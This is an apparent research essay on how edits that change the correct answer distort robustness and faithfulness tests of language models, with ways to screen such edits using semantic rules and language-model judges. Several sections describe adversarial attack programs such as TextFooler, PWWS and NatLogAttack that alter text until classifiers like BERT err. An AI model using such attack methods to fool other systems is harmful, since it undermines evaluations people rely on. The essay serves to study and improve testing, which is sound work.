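Google's model Gemma made a coding error in one case, apparently because some parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should remove the error, and CHIVE can check this by running the edited prompt. Many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so the researchers do not treat them as the truth. They score only predictions about whether a given edit changes the behaviour, and they check those predictions against the experimental results.

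This removes the need for a correct label, since whether an edit changes a model's behavior is a fact about the model. In the building example, the right prediction would be that "greyish" changes the answer, even though that makes little sense.

Prediction has its own version of the pooling problem. Someone who knows only that a model is competent can guess that "blue" will change its answer about the black suit. A high score on such edits would reflect knowledge of English rather than insight into the model. Karvonen and colleagues address this by comparing a predictor that sees only the transcript with others that can also use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activations. They judge a tool by how much it improves the predictions.

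None of the three tools the researchers tried improved the predictions, for either of the two target models or for predictors from any of the three model families. The tools' output usually described the prompt feature and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The researchers caution that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones such as deception.

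The researchers got better results when they trained two Qwen models on thousands of cases from CHIVE to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models also improved at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, a task that was absent from the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and more mixed results. The earlier study that trained models on inserted words found a similar gap between predicting and explaining.

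The same method could be applied to inserted adjectives. One predictor would see the original input, the model's answer and its explanation, and would estimate whether inserting "blue" or "greyish" will change the answer. A second predictor would do the same without the explanation. For justified flips, the explanation might improve predictions only a little, because the meaning of the sentence is already enough to predict the change. If the explanation improved predictions of unjustified flips, that would be better evidence that it conveys something about the model itself.

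## How far do answer-changing edits distort robustness scores?

An invariance test marks every edited item against its original label. If a share q of the edits changed the correct label, the model's measured accuracy is

M = (1 − q)a + qb,

where a is its accuracy on items whose label stayed the same, and b is how often it gives the outdated answer on the rest. A good model should have a low b, but a high b raises the score. A model that never makes a mistake scores only 1 − q.

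Suppose 20% of the edits changed the correct label, but the test still scores every answer against the original label. An accurate model gets 95% of the preserved items right and gives the original label on 5% of the others, so it scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. A second model ignores the edits and gives the original label 85% of the time, so it scores 0.85 and ranks above the more accurate model.

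The two scores are equal when q is one-ninth, or about 11%. By the earlier estimate, roughly the same share of random SNLI insertions fall in the hypothesis of an entailed pair, and most of those make the pair neutral. An ordinary random-insertion test could therefore have enough outdated labels to give these two models equal scores.

The problem can be worse when a program searches for edits that fool the model. The program tries many edits and keeps those that flip the model's answer, so it tends to collect edits that change the correct answer. As in faithfulness tests, a larger share of the flips is likely to be justified when the model is better.

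### What readers made of automatic attacks

Most audits of automatic edits concern programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two such programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "romantic" ride into a "baffling" and "sappy" motorbike. BERT's answer went from positive to negative, and the program recorded a successful attack, though many readers would also judge the edited review negative.

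Human judges rated how well the edits preserved meaning, from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the 4 that the researchers required. The researchers then made TextFooler stricter by adding a grammar checker and raising its similarity thresholds to match human judgments. The program applied these limits during its search, so it could keep looking after rejecting an edit, but its success rate against BERT still fell from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI, and by 71 to 88 percentage points on four other datasets. Removing the grammar check raised the SNLI rate only to 9.0%, while removing the word-similarity limit raised it to 69.8%.

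Morris and colleagues also found a reversed ranking, though of attacks rather than models. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler allowed worse edits. When both search methods used the same limits, GeneticAttack's had the higher success rate, by 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict limits and by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose ones.

These results don't reveal q, because an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label. Replacing "overlong" with "dull" in a film review changes the complaint, but the review is still negative. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a more useful test by having 378 adults label the sentiment of original reviews and of reviews altered by nine attacks. All the altered reviews had fooled a classifier. Readers gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the originals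 and 71.86% of the altered texts.

The researchers concluded that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points. The last two columns of the table are new calculations of what this implies for q. One assumes that each bad edit fully reverses the sentiment, and the other that readers can only guess the sentiment after a bad edit.

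| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Implied q if bad edits reverse the sentiment | Implied q if bad edits leave readers guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% | 86% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 43% | 86% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 33% | 65% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 23% | 46% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% | 36% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 6% | 12% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% | 7% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 3% | 5% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2% | 3% |
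| All nine | 71.9% | 22% | 44% |

BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack all use a language model to propose words that fit the context. Like the naturalness filters, this method doesn't rule out words that change the answer, since "wonderful" and "terrible" fit equally well before "film".

TextFooler does much better here than its ratings for meaning suggest, although both studies used reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. Most of its successes on sentiment seem to be real classifier errors, even if the altered text reads badly. The steep fall in successful attacks under stricter limits therefore exaggerates how many of the original attacks were invalid, since some of those lost must have been awkward sentences with the right label.

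Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words an attack changed and how often readers kept the original label. So a tester can't assume an edit preserves the label just because it is small. But all nine attacks in the study replace words, and readers may respond differently to insertions.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the word replacements made by PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, on 4,140 news items. Of 26,600 replacements, only about 20% matched the sense of the original word, and 75% were synonyms of some other sense of it. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in "The agent recommends not travelling", but not in "I recommend this film". A program classified the replacements, so the percentages include its mistakes.

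Items averaged more than six replacements, so nearly every one must have contained a word in the wrong sense. Yet readers in the later study still gave about three-quarters of the PWWS-altered reviews their original label. Topic and sentiment usually depend on many words, so they can stay the same despite some bad replacements, whereas an NLI label can depend on a single adjective and is more easily changed.

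### What "around 90% invalid" means

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 kinds of attack to five language tasks, three of them forms of NLI. They reported that around 90% of the examples from most existing attack programs changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

In their breakdown, automatic filters first removed 60–80% of the examples because the edit failed to cause errors in the other models in the study or changed too much of the text. Of the remaining examples, 30–40% were rejected because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and 20–30% because the label had changed. Examples with a clearly changed label therefore made up only about 4–12% of everything the attacks produced.

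But the smaller total doesn't help a tester who uses only the successful attacks. All the examples that reached annotators had fooled three models. A fifth or more of them had a changed label, and about another third had no agreed label. An edit that changes three models' predictions is probably more likely than most to have changed the correct answer, so filtering for attacks that work on every model may raise q.

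Human checking did not remove every doubtful case. In one published example, a program changed "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which strangers had influenced your life the most. The benchmark still treats the edited question as equivalent to a question about influence. The annotators presumably read "infected" as a slip for "influenced", but a model that took it literally would lose a point.

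About 35% of the 4,978 test items did not go through this check because the researchers considered them valid by construction or took them from datasets that people had already checked. Some of these items only add a web address or repeat "and true is true", which is unlikely to change the answer.

### Irrelevant clauses in mathematics problems

A more recent argument concerns GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18.

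*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested models on problems with an added "NoOp" clause, which seems relevant but doesn't affect the solution. Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by up to 65%. The paper suggests that models match patterns from their training data, where problems contain only the information needed to solve them.

Readers can disagree about whether such a clause is irrelevant because, as with implicature in NLI, they assume that a writer has a reason for including a detail. Suppose a tester adds one of three invented clauses to Janet's problem. If the clause is "Five of the eggs are brown", the answer is still $18. If it is "Five of the eggs are smaller than average", the strict answer is also $18, but a reader may wonder why anyone would mention size unless small eggs sell for less. If it is "Five of the eggs are cracked", many readers would expect Janet to sell fewer eggs,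 and the problem no longer has a clear answer.

A tester could choose a clause that has nothing to do with the story, but the text may then read unnaturally. *DIMSUM* (2025) discusses a problem from another dataset, GSM-IC, in which a sentence about a brother's shoe size interrupts a story about Lucy's bank account. The shoe size is irrelevant, but it makes the problem awkward or even incoherent, so a model's response may reveal little about how the model handles normal text. The most useful clauses belong in the story, but no sensible reader would use them in the calculation.

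Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built a new set of NoOp problems because the original set was never released. They also made a control set whose clauses have the same length and contain the same numbers, but give neutral descriptions that are less tempting to use. This control works like the matched paraphrase in the previous comparisons, separating the effect of a tempting clause from the effect of a longer problem with more numbers.

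They then traced the failures inside Llama 3.3 70B to the stage where the model selects which operations to perform, between layers 22 and 36 of 80. Some of the components involved promote the wrong plan and others suppress it. When the researchers amplified the second group, the model solved 51% of the NoOp problems it had previously failed. This suggests that in many of those cases the model already had what it needed to reach the intended answer, which is some evidence that the failures were real errors. It can't show that the intended answer was the only reasonable one, because the researchers used that answer to define the "wrong plan".

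Clauses that change the answer could fully explain the largest reported fall only if they made up about two-thirds of the added clauses, which seems unlikely because people designed those clauses to be irrelevant. But they could easily explain a fall of a few points. The three models Qu and Gomes studied all date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published NoOp results for the leading models of late 2026, which are far better at mathematics.

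Edits can distort a score even when the tester knows every new answer. The main part of *GSM-Symbolic* changes the names and numbers in 100 problems to make 5,000 variants, and a program can compute each answer exactly. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original 25 models. They treated the 50 variants of each problem as related, not independent, and found a significant change in accuracy for only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Their study did not cover the NoOp clauses.

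### Faults planted in research papers

In longer texts, even experts may disagree about whether an edit matters. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested programs that write peer reviews. They used a language model to plant faults in 133 published papers on AI. Some edits exaggerated a finding, for example by changing a claim to outperform certain earlier methods into a claim to outperform all existing ones. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion, as when a score in a table was changed from 0.907 to 0.807.

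Three researchers checked 92 of the edited papers and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. On the papers that more than one of them checked, however, their agreement on this question was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for example, about inserting the word "significant", which could be a false statistical claim or could just mean "large".

If the question had two possible answers, an agreement score of 0.20 means that two annotators agreed 60% of the time. They would agree about that often if each judged 72% of the edits harmful, independently of the other. Taking the majority vote of three such annotators would raise the share judged harmful from 72% to 81%. The reported 90.2% may therefore overstate how clearly harmful the edits were, though the overlapping sample was small.

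None of the 12 reviewing systems reacted significantly more to the planted faults than to harmless edits, such as a switch from American to British spelling. This held for the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score.

Harmless edits among the supposed faults would make a good reviewer look less sensitive, but the effect is too small to explain this result. Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial "oracle" reviewer that always mentions the planted fault and gives a lower score. On their combined measure of sensitivity, the oracle scored 1.70 and the best real system 0.13. If only 72% of the edits were harmful and the oracle ignored the rest, it would score about 1.2. Even if only 10% were harmful, it would score about 0.17. These estimates are rough because they assume that a real system's reviews vary no more than the oracle's. The tested systems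 used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and newer ones may do better.

### Edits that models write for themselves

Outdated labels are a problem for invariance tests. Contrast tests can have the opposite problem, where an edit meant to produce a particular new answer doesn't. This happens often when a language model writes the edit.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) asked seven models to revise an input so that their own answer would become a given target. One problem starts with a box holding 2 pounds of jelly beans. Adding brownies triples the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and adding gummy worms doubles the total, giving (2 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 70B solved this correctly. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25.

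The intended answer was 25, but the model changed the initial 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. Given the edited problem as a new question, the model answered 26. A tester who used 25 as the new label would mark a correct answer of 22 wrong. Changing the 2 pounds to 3.5 would have given 25.

The researchers call a revision valid if the model's own later answer matches the target. On GSM8K, between 0% and 13% of revisions were valid, depending on the model. The range rose to 17–86% when the earlier conversation, including the target, was still in the model's context. The mathematics had not changed, so the target in the request probably influenced the models' answers. On film reviews, 42–99% of revisions were valid without the earlier conversation.

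Even a valid revision in this sense may have the wrong label, because a model can make the same mistake when it writes the revision and when it answers it. Such errors matter little when testing whether a model can predict its own behaviour, but a great deal if someone reuses the revisions to score other models.

Asking for smaller edits can make the problem worse. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that when models could edit freely, they usually changed their own predictions but altered far more of the text than necessary. When asked for minimal edits, they typically changed too little to alter the prediction. A set of minimal contrast items made this way may therefore contain many whose correct answer did not change.

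Separate editing programs have similar trouble with specialist text. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) tried three of them on statements from the US central bank, which a classifier sorts by whether they favour tighter or looser policy. The most successful program got the classifier to give the target label 74% of the time, but central bank employees rated the plausibility of its edits at only 2.12 out of 5. They commented that it misused technical terms and sometimes contradicted the rest of the sentence. The ratings are imprecise because the employees saw only five examples from each program. But if an expert can't tell what policy a garbled sentence supports, the classifier's new answer doesn't show what the correct label is.

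### When a conclusion survives bad labels

A large automatic test can often support a general conclusion even if some of its labels are wrong, and the formula for measured accuracy shows when it can.

If a model's score is low enough, bad labels can't explain it. When a share q of the labels is wrong, a model with a measured score of M can score at most M / (1 − q) on the sound items. On *Adversarial GLUE*, the average score of ELECTRA, a model from 2020, fell from 93% on the original tasks to 42%. Even if a fifth of the labels were still wrong after checking, and every one of them counted against the model, it would have scored at most 52% on the rest. It is therefore safe to conclude that these edits fool ELECTRA. The score doesn't measure how often such edits occur, because Wang and colleagues had selected many of them for fooling similar models.

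If two models take the same edited items, their ranking is correct whenever their scores differ by more than q. In the opening example, the gap is only 0.08 while q is 0.2, and the ranking is in fact wrong. With a smaller gap, the ranking is still correct if both models give the outdated answer equally often on the changed items. This may be roughly true of two models of similar ability, but it is unlikely for a strong model and a weak one, because noticing that the answer has changed is part of what makes a model strong.

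For the same reason, a larger test set doesn't help. Random errors tend to cancel out with more items, but outdated labels count against the better model every time, so the estimate gets more precise but stays wrong.

Comparing scores on two kinds of edit can work well if both have about the same share of bad labels, since most of the distortion then affects both scores. To find out whether a model handles adverbs worse than adjectives, a tester could compare the two scores without knowing q exactly. But the shares may well differ. In entailed caption pairs, for instance, adding adjectives to the hypotheses changes far more labels than adding them to the premises, so a model that handled both perfectly would appear much worse at hypotheses.

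Bad labels also matter more as models improve. If 2% of all labels are outdated, a model that is wrong on 30% of the correctly labelled items has a measured error rate of at most 31.4%. For a model that is wrong on only 1% of those items, the same outdated labels can raise the measured error rate to about 3%, and about two-thirds of its recorded errors would then come from those labels.

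## Can edits be screened by rule, by model or by both?

A tester has to find the edits that change the correct answer before running the test, so that outdated labels don't affect the score. Semantic rules can classify some edits automatically, and a language model could judge the rest.

### A screening procedure

A rule-based screen needs five steps:

1. Parse the sentence to find the noun or verb that the new word modifies.
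2. Mark that position as upward, downward or neither.
3. Look up the modifier's class, preferably together with the noun.
4. Work out whether the edit strengthens or weakens the sentence, and use the twelve-cell table to find which labels the edited pair can have.
5. Accept the edit if the label must stay the same, relabel it if the label must change to a particular new one, and otherwise send it to a judge.

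Suppose the premise is "A woman without an umbrella is walking a dog" and the hypothesis is "A woman is walking an animal", so the label is entailment. The next table shows the procedure applied to five insertions.

| Insertion | Position | Class | Effect | Possible labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "large" before "dog" | Upward | Subsective | Strengthens the premise | Entailment | Accept |
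| "broken" before "umbrella" | Downward | Subsective | Weakens the premise | Entailment or neutral | Judge |
| "large" before "animal" | Upward | Subsective | Strengthens the hypothesis | Any | Judge |
| "imaginary" before "dog" | Upward | Privative | Neither | Not in the table | Judge |
| "not" after the hypothesis's "is" | Verb phrase | Denies | Reverses the hypothesis | Contradiction | Relabel |

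A judge would quickly see that the umbrella is irrelevant to the hypothesis, so "broken" leaves the label at entailment. The rules can't show this because they track only whether a sentence gets stronger or weaker. The last decision comes from MacCartney and Manning's seven relations and assumes that both sentences are about the same woman.

An invariance test would then use the edits that are still entailments, and a contrast test would use those with a known new label. A faithfulness study should keep both kinds and record each edit's label.

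### How well programs mark positions

Programs for the second step have existed for years. Provers such as MonaLog use the same markings to derive new sentences from a premise and check whether the hypothesis is among them.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, built a simple program that marks positions in a sentence as upward, downward or neither. It parses the sentence and looks for words on a fixed list, such as "not", "few", "without" and "most". Choi compared its labels with those in MED, a 2019 benchmark that gives the direction of the edited position in 5,382 sentence pairs. The labels matched for 88.3% of the pairs. They matched for 96% of the positions the program marked as downward, 84% of those it marked as upward and only 58% of those it marked as neither.

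About 61% of MED's items are downward, far more than in ordinary text, so missing a trigger word often leads a program to the wrong answer there. Choi also hand-checked 150 hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI (the broader corpus of Williams, Nangia and Bowman) that the program had marked as entirely upward. Of these, 138 (92%) were entirely upward by full linguistic judgment. The errors include conditionals and questions, which the program does not handle.

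*Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026), a follow-up study, supports the earlier assumption that captions contain few downward positions. Choi ran the program on the development sets of both corpora and found a trigger word in 551 of 9,986 SNLI hypotheses (about 6%) and 3,329 of 10,000 MNLI hypotheses (about 33%). A tester who treated every position as upward would therefore make few errors on captions, but would risk errors on up to a third of the MNLI hypotheses.

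Better software would remove only some of the remaining errors. In a second manual check, Choi disagreed with the program on 25 of 200 hypotheses. About 15 of these disagreements came from gaps in the word list or from words with several meanings. The other 10 or so involved words such as "only" and "many", whose direction semanticists dispute. A screen should probably send any sentence that contains such a word to a judge.

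### NatLogAttack

*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) is the closest precedent for the whole procedure, but it generates edits instead of checking them. It starts from a labelled pair and chooses the label that the edited pair should have. The program marks the positions in the hypothesis, then inserts, deletes or replaces words to produce the required relation between the old hypothesis and the new one. A small language model ranks the results by fluency, and the program tries at most 100 of them in each round until the tested model mislabels one.

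It uses six rules. The third column compares them with the label table and is not part of the original paper.

| Original label → intended label | Required relation | Is the new label certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment → entailment | The old hypothesis entails the new one | Yes |
| Contradiction → contradiction | The new hypothesis entails the old one | Yes |
| Neutral → neutral | The new hypothesis entails the old one | No, it may become contradiction |
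| Entailment → contradiction | The old hypothesis contradicts the new one | Yes |
| Entailment → neutral | The old hypothesis neither entails nor contradicts the new one | No, the premise may settle it |
| Contradiction → entailment | The new hypothesis is true whenever the old one is false | Yes |

The "blue suit" example breaks the third rule, because the new hypothesis entails the old one but the pair goes from neutral to contradiction. The fifth rule fails when the premise already contains the added detail, such as the colour of a guitar. Both rules use only the two hypotheses, but a sound rule would also have to depend on the premise.

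NatLogAttack also does not look up the class of an adjective, and treats every adjective-noun phrase as narrower than the noun. Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that this does not guarantee the intended label, and rely on the fluency ranking to remove bad candidates. That ranking could easily place "former student" above an odd but harmless phrase.

A correctly labelled pair can still contain a nonsensical sentence. The program produced a version of "I can't speak German confidently at all" that ends in "on trampoline". Someone who can't speak German at all can't speak it on a trampoline either, so the pair is still an entailment. But we learn little from a model's answer to it about how the model handles normal English.

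Zheng and Zhu had at least three crowd workers label each example. In their main results, an attack counts as successful only if it both fooled the model and had its intended label chosen by most workers. For edits meant to preserve the label, the success rate ranged from 35.7% to 59.7% across several datasets and two models. An attack could fail because the model answered correctly or because the workers rejected the label, so the success rate doesn't measure how often people agreed with the rules.

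Against BERT, NatLogAttack succeeded on 57.9% of MED's upward items, while TextFooler, another attack program, succeeded on 47.8%. On SNLI, which is built from image captions, the rates were 35.7% and 34.5%, so NatLogAttack's use of logic gave it little practical advantage there.

Rules can also supply labels for new test items. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (November 2026) began with 559 items labelled "yes", 85 labelled "no" and 104 labelled "unknown". To get more "unknown" items, the researchers used the fact that replacing an expression with a more specific one does not generally preserve entailment.

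### Can a language model be the judge?

Early models handled these inferences unevenly. MED and MoNLI, a 2020 benchmark of word substitutions with and without negation, were built to expose the problem. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa that Zheng and Zhu attacked got about 82% and 71% of MED's downward items right, respectively. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, but no scores for them on either benchmark seem to be available.

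Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) also used small models in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*. They gave three tasks to 12 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One was the simplified task of Pavlick and Callison-Burch, in which a model decides whether a sentence entails the version with an added adjective. In another, models judged whether a red car is a red vehicle and whether a small elephant is a small animal. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions often did worse than the basic versions.

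Some of the scores suggest that the models were hardly doing the task. Three different models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the second. The measure was weighted F1, which averages a score for each answer according to how common the answer is. If a model always gives the same answer, and that answer is correct for a share p of the items, its weighted F1 is

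2p² / (1 + p).

About 85% of the items in the first task are not entailed, so always answering "no" gives a score of about 78.5. When two answers are equally common, always giving the same one scores 33.3. These models probably gave the same answer to every item.

Yet Dhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier that predicted the right answer from the models' internal activations at better than chance. The models therefore contained information that they did not use when they answered. A weak model's verdict may underestimate what the model represents, but a screen has to rely on that verdict.

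Ross and colleagues tested larger models, all from 2024 or earlier, on questions they had also asked people, such as whether a fake watch is still a watch. When a short story made the answer clear, the best models were about as accurate as people. Most models also did as well on phrases absent from a large collection of web text as on common ones, which is encouraging because random insertion creates many unfamiliar phrases.

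Without a story, the models had to match the spread of human ratings, and the best did so for at most 75% of the phrases. On a more lenient measure, which required a model's single rating to fall within one standard deviation of the human average, a simple rule beat every model except Llama 3 70B. The rule gave "definitely yes" to all phrases with traditionally subsective adjectives and "unsure" to all those with traditionally privative ones.

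The rule did badly when the researchers compared whole distributions. Its average divergence from the human ratings was 0.40, against 0.17 for Llama 3 70B, where 0 is a perfect match. But the model also matched people much less closely on privative adjectives than on subsective ones:

| Source of ratings | Privative adjectives | Subsective adjectives | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
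| Same probability for all five answers | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| One fixed answer per class | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

For words like "fake", spreading the probability evenly over the five answers matched people's answers more closely than the model's probabilities did. The model was overconfident on the phrases that readers disagree about. A judge that is overconfident in this way would give a definite label to an edit that has none, so a tester should ask it for a distribution, or use several judges, and set aside edits without a clear majority.

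### What current studies check

Few studies of inserted words check whether the insertion changes the correct label. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had GPT-4o write 20 insertions for each of 1,000 items from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. They read 150 of the results and confirmed that each was coherent and had exactly one changed word. They did not report whether the correct label had changed.

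On e-SNLI, the inserted words probably often changed the correct label. GPT-4o put half of the words into hypotheses, and a third of the pairs were entailments, so about 16% of insertions added a detail to an entailed hypothesis. Most such details make the pair neutral. The four tested models changed their answers on 11% to 15% of insertions, so a large part of these changes could be justified.

This does little harm to the study's main result. When the models reviewed and rewrote their own explanations, the share that omitted the inserted word fell from 54.8% to 36.0% with the best method. Rewriting an explanation doesn't change the answer, so both figures come from the same mix of justified and unjustified flips. A comparison between the four models would be less reliable because that mix may differ from model to model.

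Studies that change a larger part of the input often depend on instructions to the editing model. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tell a language model to change one concept in a question, such as a job applicant's age, and keep everything else the same. They assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. In their opening example, though, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and wrote that a 54-year-old probably had more work experience. Editing the age would also change what a reader infers about experience, even if the editor followed its instructions perfectly. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about its editor and lists imperfect edits among its limitations.

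A hand audit at least shows how often the editor fails. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, a program removes an object from a photo, and automatic filters then keep 35% to 41% of the candidates. The researchers checked 141 examples and found both the edit and its description correct in 124 (87.9%), with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Three other annotators independently judged 60 pairs of images. They found the right object gone in 93.3% of their judgments but the task still coherent in only 86.1%, so some edits were judged to remove the right object and still make the task incoherent.

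### Two judges against human labels

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, provides the best evidence on how well language models screen edits. The study is about probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as sentiment from a model's internal activations. To test whether a probe for one property also responds to another, Klein needed edits that changed only the second. In restaurant reviews, for example, an edit had to change the opinion of the food but not the opinion of the service.

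Two language models compared the texts in each pair without being told which text was edited or what was supposed to have changed. Klein accepted an edit only if both models found the intended change, no change in the other property, no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency.

Five people had already labelled each restaurant review, so the judges could be checked against those labels. In 89 of the 529 pairs, a set that Klein had deliberately enlarged, the edit had failed to produce the intended label. The two judges together rejected 84% of the failed edits but accepted only half of the correct ones. Screening raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%.

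Klein also planted errors in edits that both judges had accepted. The judges rarely accepted a reversed opinion (6% to 8%) or garbled text (up to 10%). One judge accepted 58% to 68% of the edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, though the stricter second judge caught most of these. Both judges accepted 52% to 88% of changes to minor facts.

Klein's rule tolerates minor changes by design, which makes sense for sentiment but would be a serious fault in NLI, where the colour of a suit can decide the label. A judge of inserted modifiers should therefore label the edited premise and hypothesis without seeing the original label, rather than assess whether the meaning is roughly the same.

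### An error budget

Suppose a program makes 1,000 insertions, all in the hypotheses of caption pairs. Going by the earlier estimates for entailed hypotheses, suppose that 300 of these edits change the answer. If a screen catches 80% of these and passes 90% of the others, it lets through 60 bad edits and 630 good ones. The contamination, or share of accepted edits that are bad, falls from 30% to

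60 / (60 + 630) ≈ 8.7%.

More generally, if c is the share of bad edits that the screen catches and k is the share of good edits that it keeps, then

odds of a bad edit after screening = odds before × (1 − c) / k.

A strict screen can do worse than a lenient one. Klein's judges caught more of the bad edits (84%) but kept only half of the good ones. At those rates, they would pass 48 bad edits and 350 good ones here, so 12.1% of the edits they passed would be bad.

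The rules can help by accepting some edits first, so that the judge has fewer to check. When every insertion is in a hypothesis, the rules guarantee that the contradictions are labeled correctly, which covers about 333 of the 1,000 edits. The judge then checks only the other 667, which include all 300 bad edits.

| Screen | Contamination | Good edits kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Judge that catches 80% and keeps 90% | 8.7% | 90% |
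| The same judge, after the rules | 8.3% | 95% |
| Judges as strict as Klein's | 12.1% | 50% |
| The same strict judges, after the rules | 8.5% | 74% |

The rules cut a good judge's work by a third but otherwise add little. They help a strict judge much more because they keep good edits that it would have rejected. But any edit the rules wrongly accept goes into the test. If 2% of the edits they accepted had changed the label, contamination with the good judge would be about 9.0%, slightly worse than with that judge alone.

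For a model that makes very few errors, even 9% contamination is far too much. To cut contamination to 2% while keeping 90% of the good edits, the screen would have to catch about 96% of the bad ones. Two judges who each catch 80%, and whose mistakes are independent, would come close, at 2.1%. Adding judges is useful only if they make different mistakes. If the second judge misses exactly the same bad edits as the first and rejects another 10% of the good ones, contamination rises to 9.6%.

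The tester also has to measure these rates, since a screen's performance on restaurant reviews may not carry over to captions. By reading 200 accepted edits, the tester could estimate a contamination rate of 9% to within about 4 percentage points. Reading a sample of the rejected edits would show how many good ones the screen discards.

### What screening does to the test

Even if every remaining edit is valid, a test can give misleading results when the screen has removed the difficult ones. Klein's judges accepted 93% of the edits that swapped a person's gender in a short biography, but only 13% of one set of edits that swapped religious or sexual identity in online comments. Many of those comments made claims about the group itself, so changing the group changed the claim. A tester studying discrimination would lose most of the relevant examples.

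The choice of filter barely changed Klein's ranking of the probes, but it did change the size of the effect in the restaurant reviews. There, the most accurate probes' scores for sensitivity to the wrong property ranged from 0.41 to 1.15 on all edits and from 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted ones. A score of 1 means that the edit moved the probe as much as a real change in the target property. Screening inserted adjectives may likewise change rankings less than error rates. Judges who must agree will tend to reject cases like "exultantly", and the remaining edits may be easier for a model than those it would receive in use.

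The other danger is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the tested model. Suppose a model wrongly changes its answer on 50 of 1,000 answer-preserving edits, an error rate of 5%. If the judge makes the same mistake on 30 of them, it will reject those edits as answer-changing. That leaves 20 errors on 970 edits, or 2.1%, which is less than half the true error rate. If the judge relabels the edits instead of rejecting them, the 30 errors count as correct answers.

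This danger is greatest when one model does both jobs. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an edit changes the label by having the model that wrote the edit classify it. Llama 3 8B reached nearly 100% on film reviews by this measure, but a failed edit can still count as a success if the model misclassifies it. Klein used judges that differed from the models under study, though one judge came from the same family as one of those models.

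The rules are not learned from the tested model's training text, so their mistakes are less likely to match the model's. A tester can also use the rules to check the judge, by mixing in edits that should keep the original label under the rules, such as adding "large" before "dog" in the premise, and counting how often the judge reports a change. Whenever it does, the judge, the rule or the original label must be wrong, and a person needs to read only those cases.
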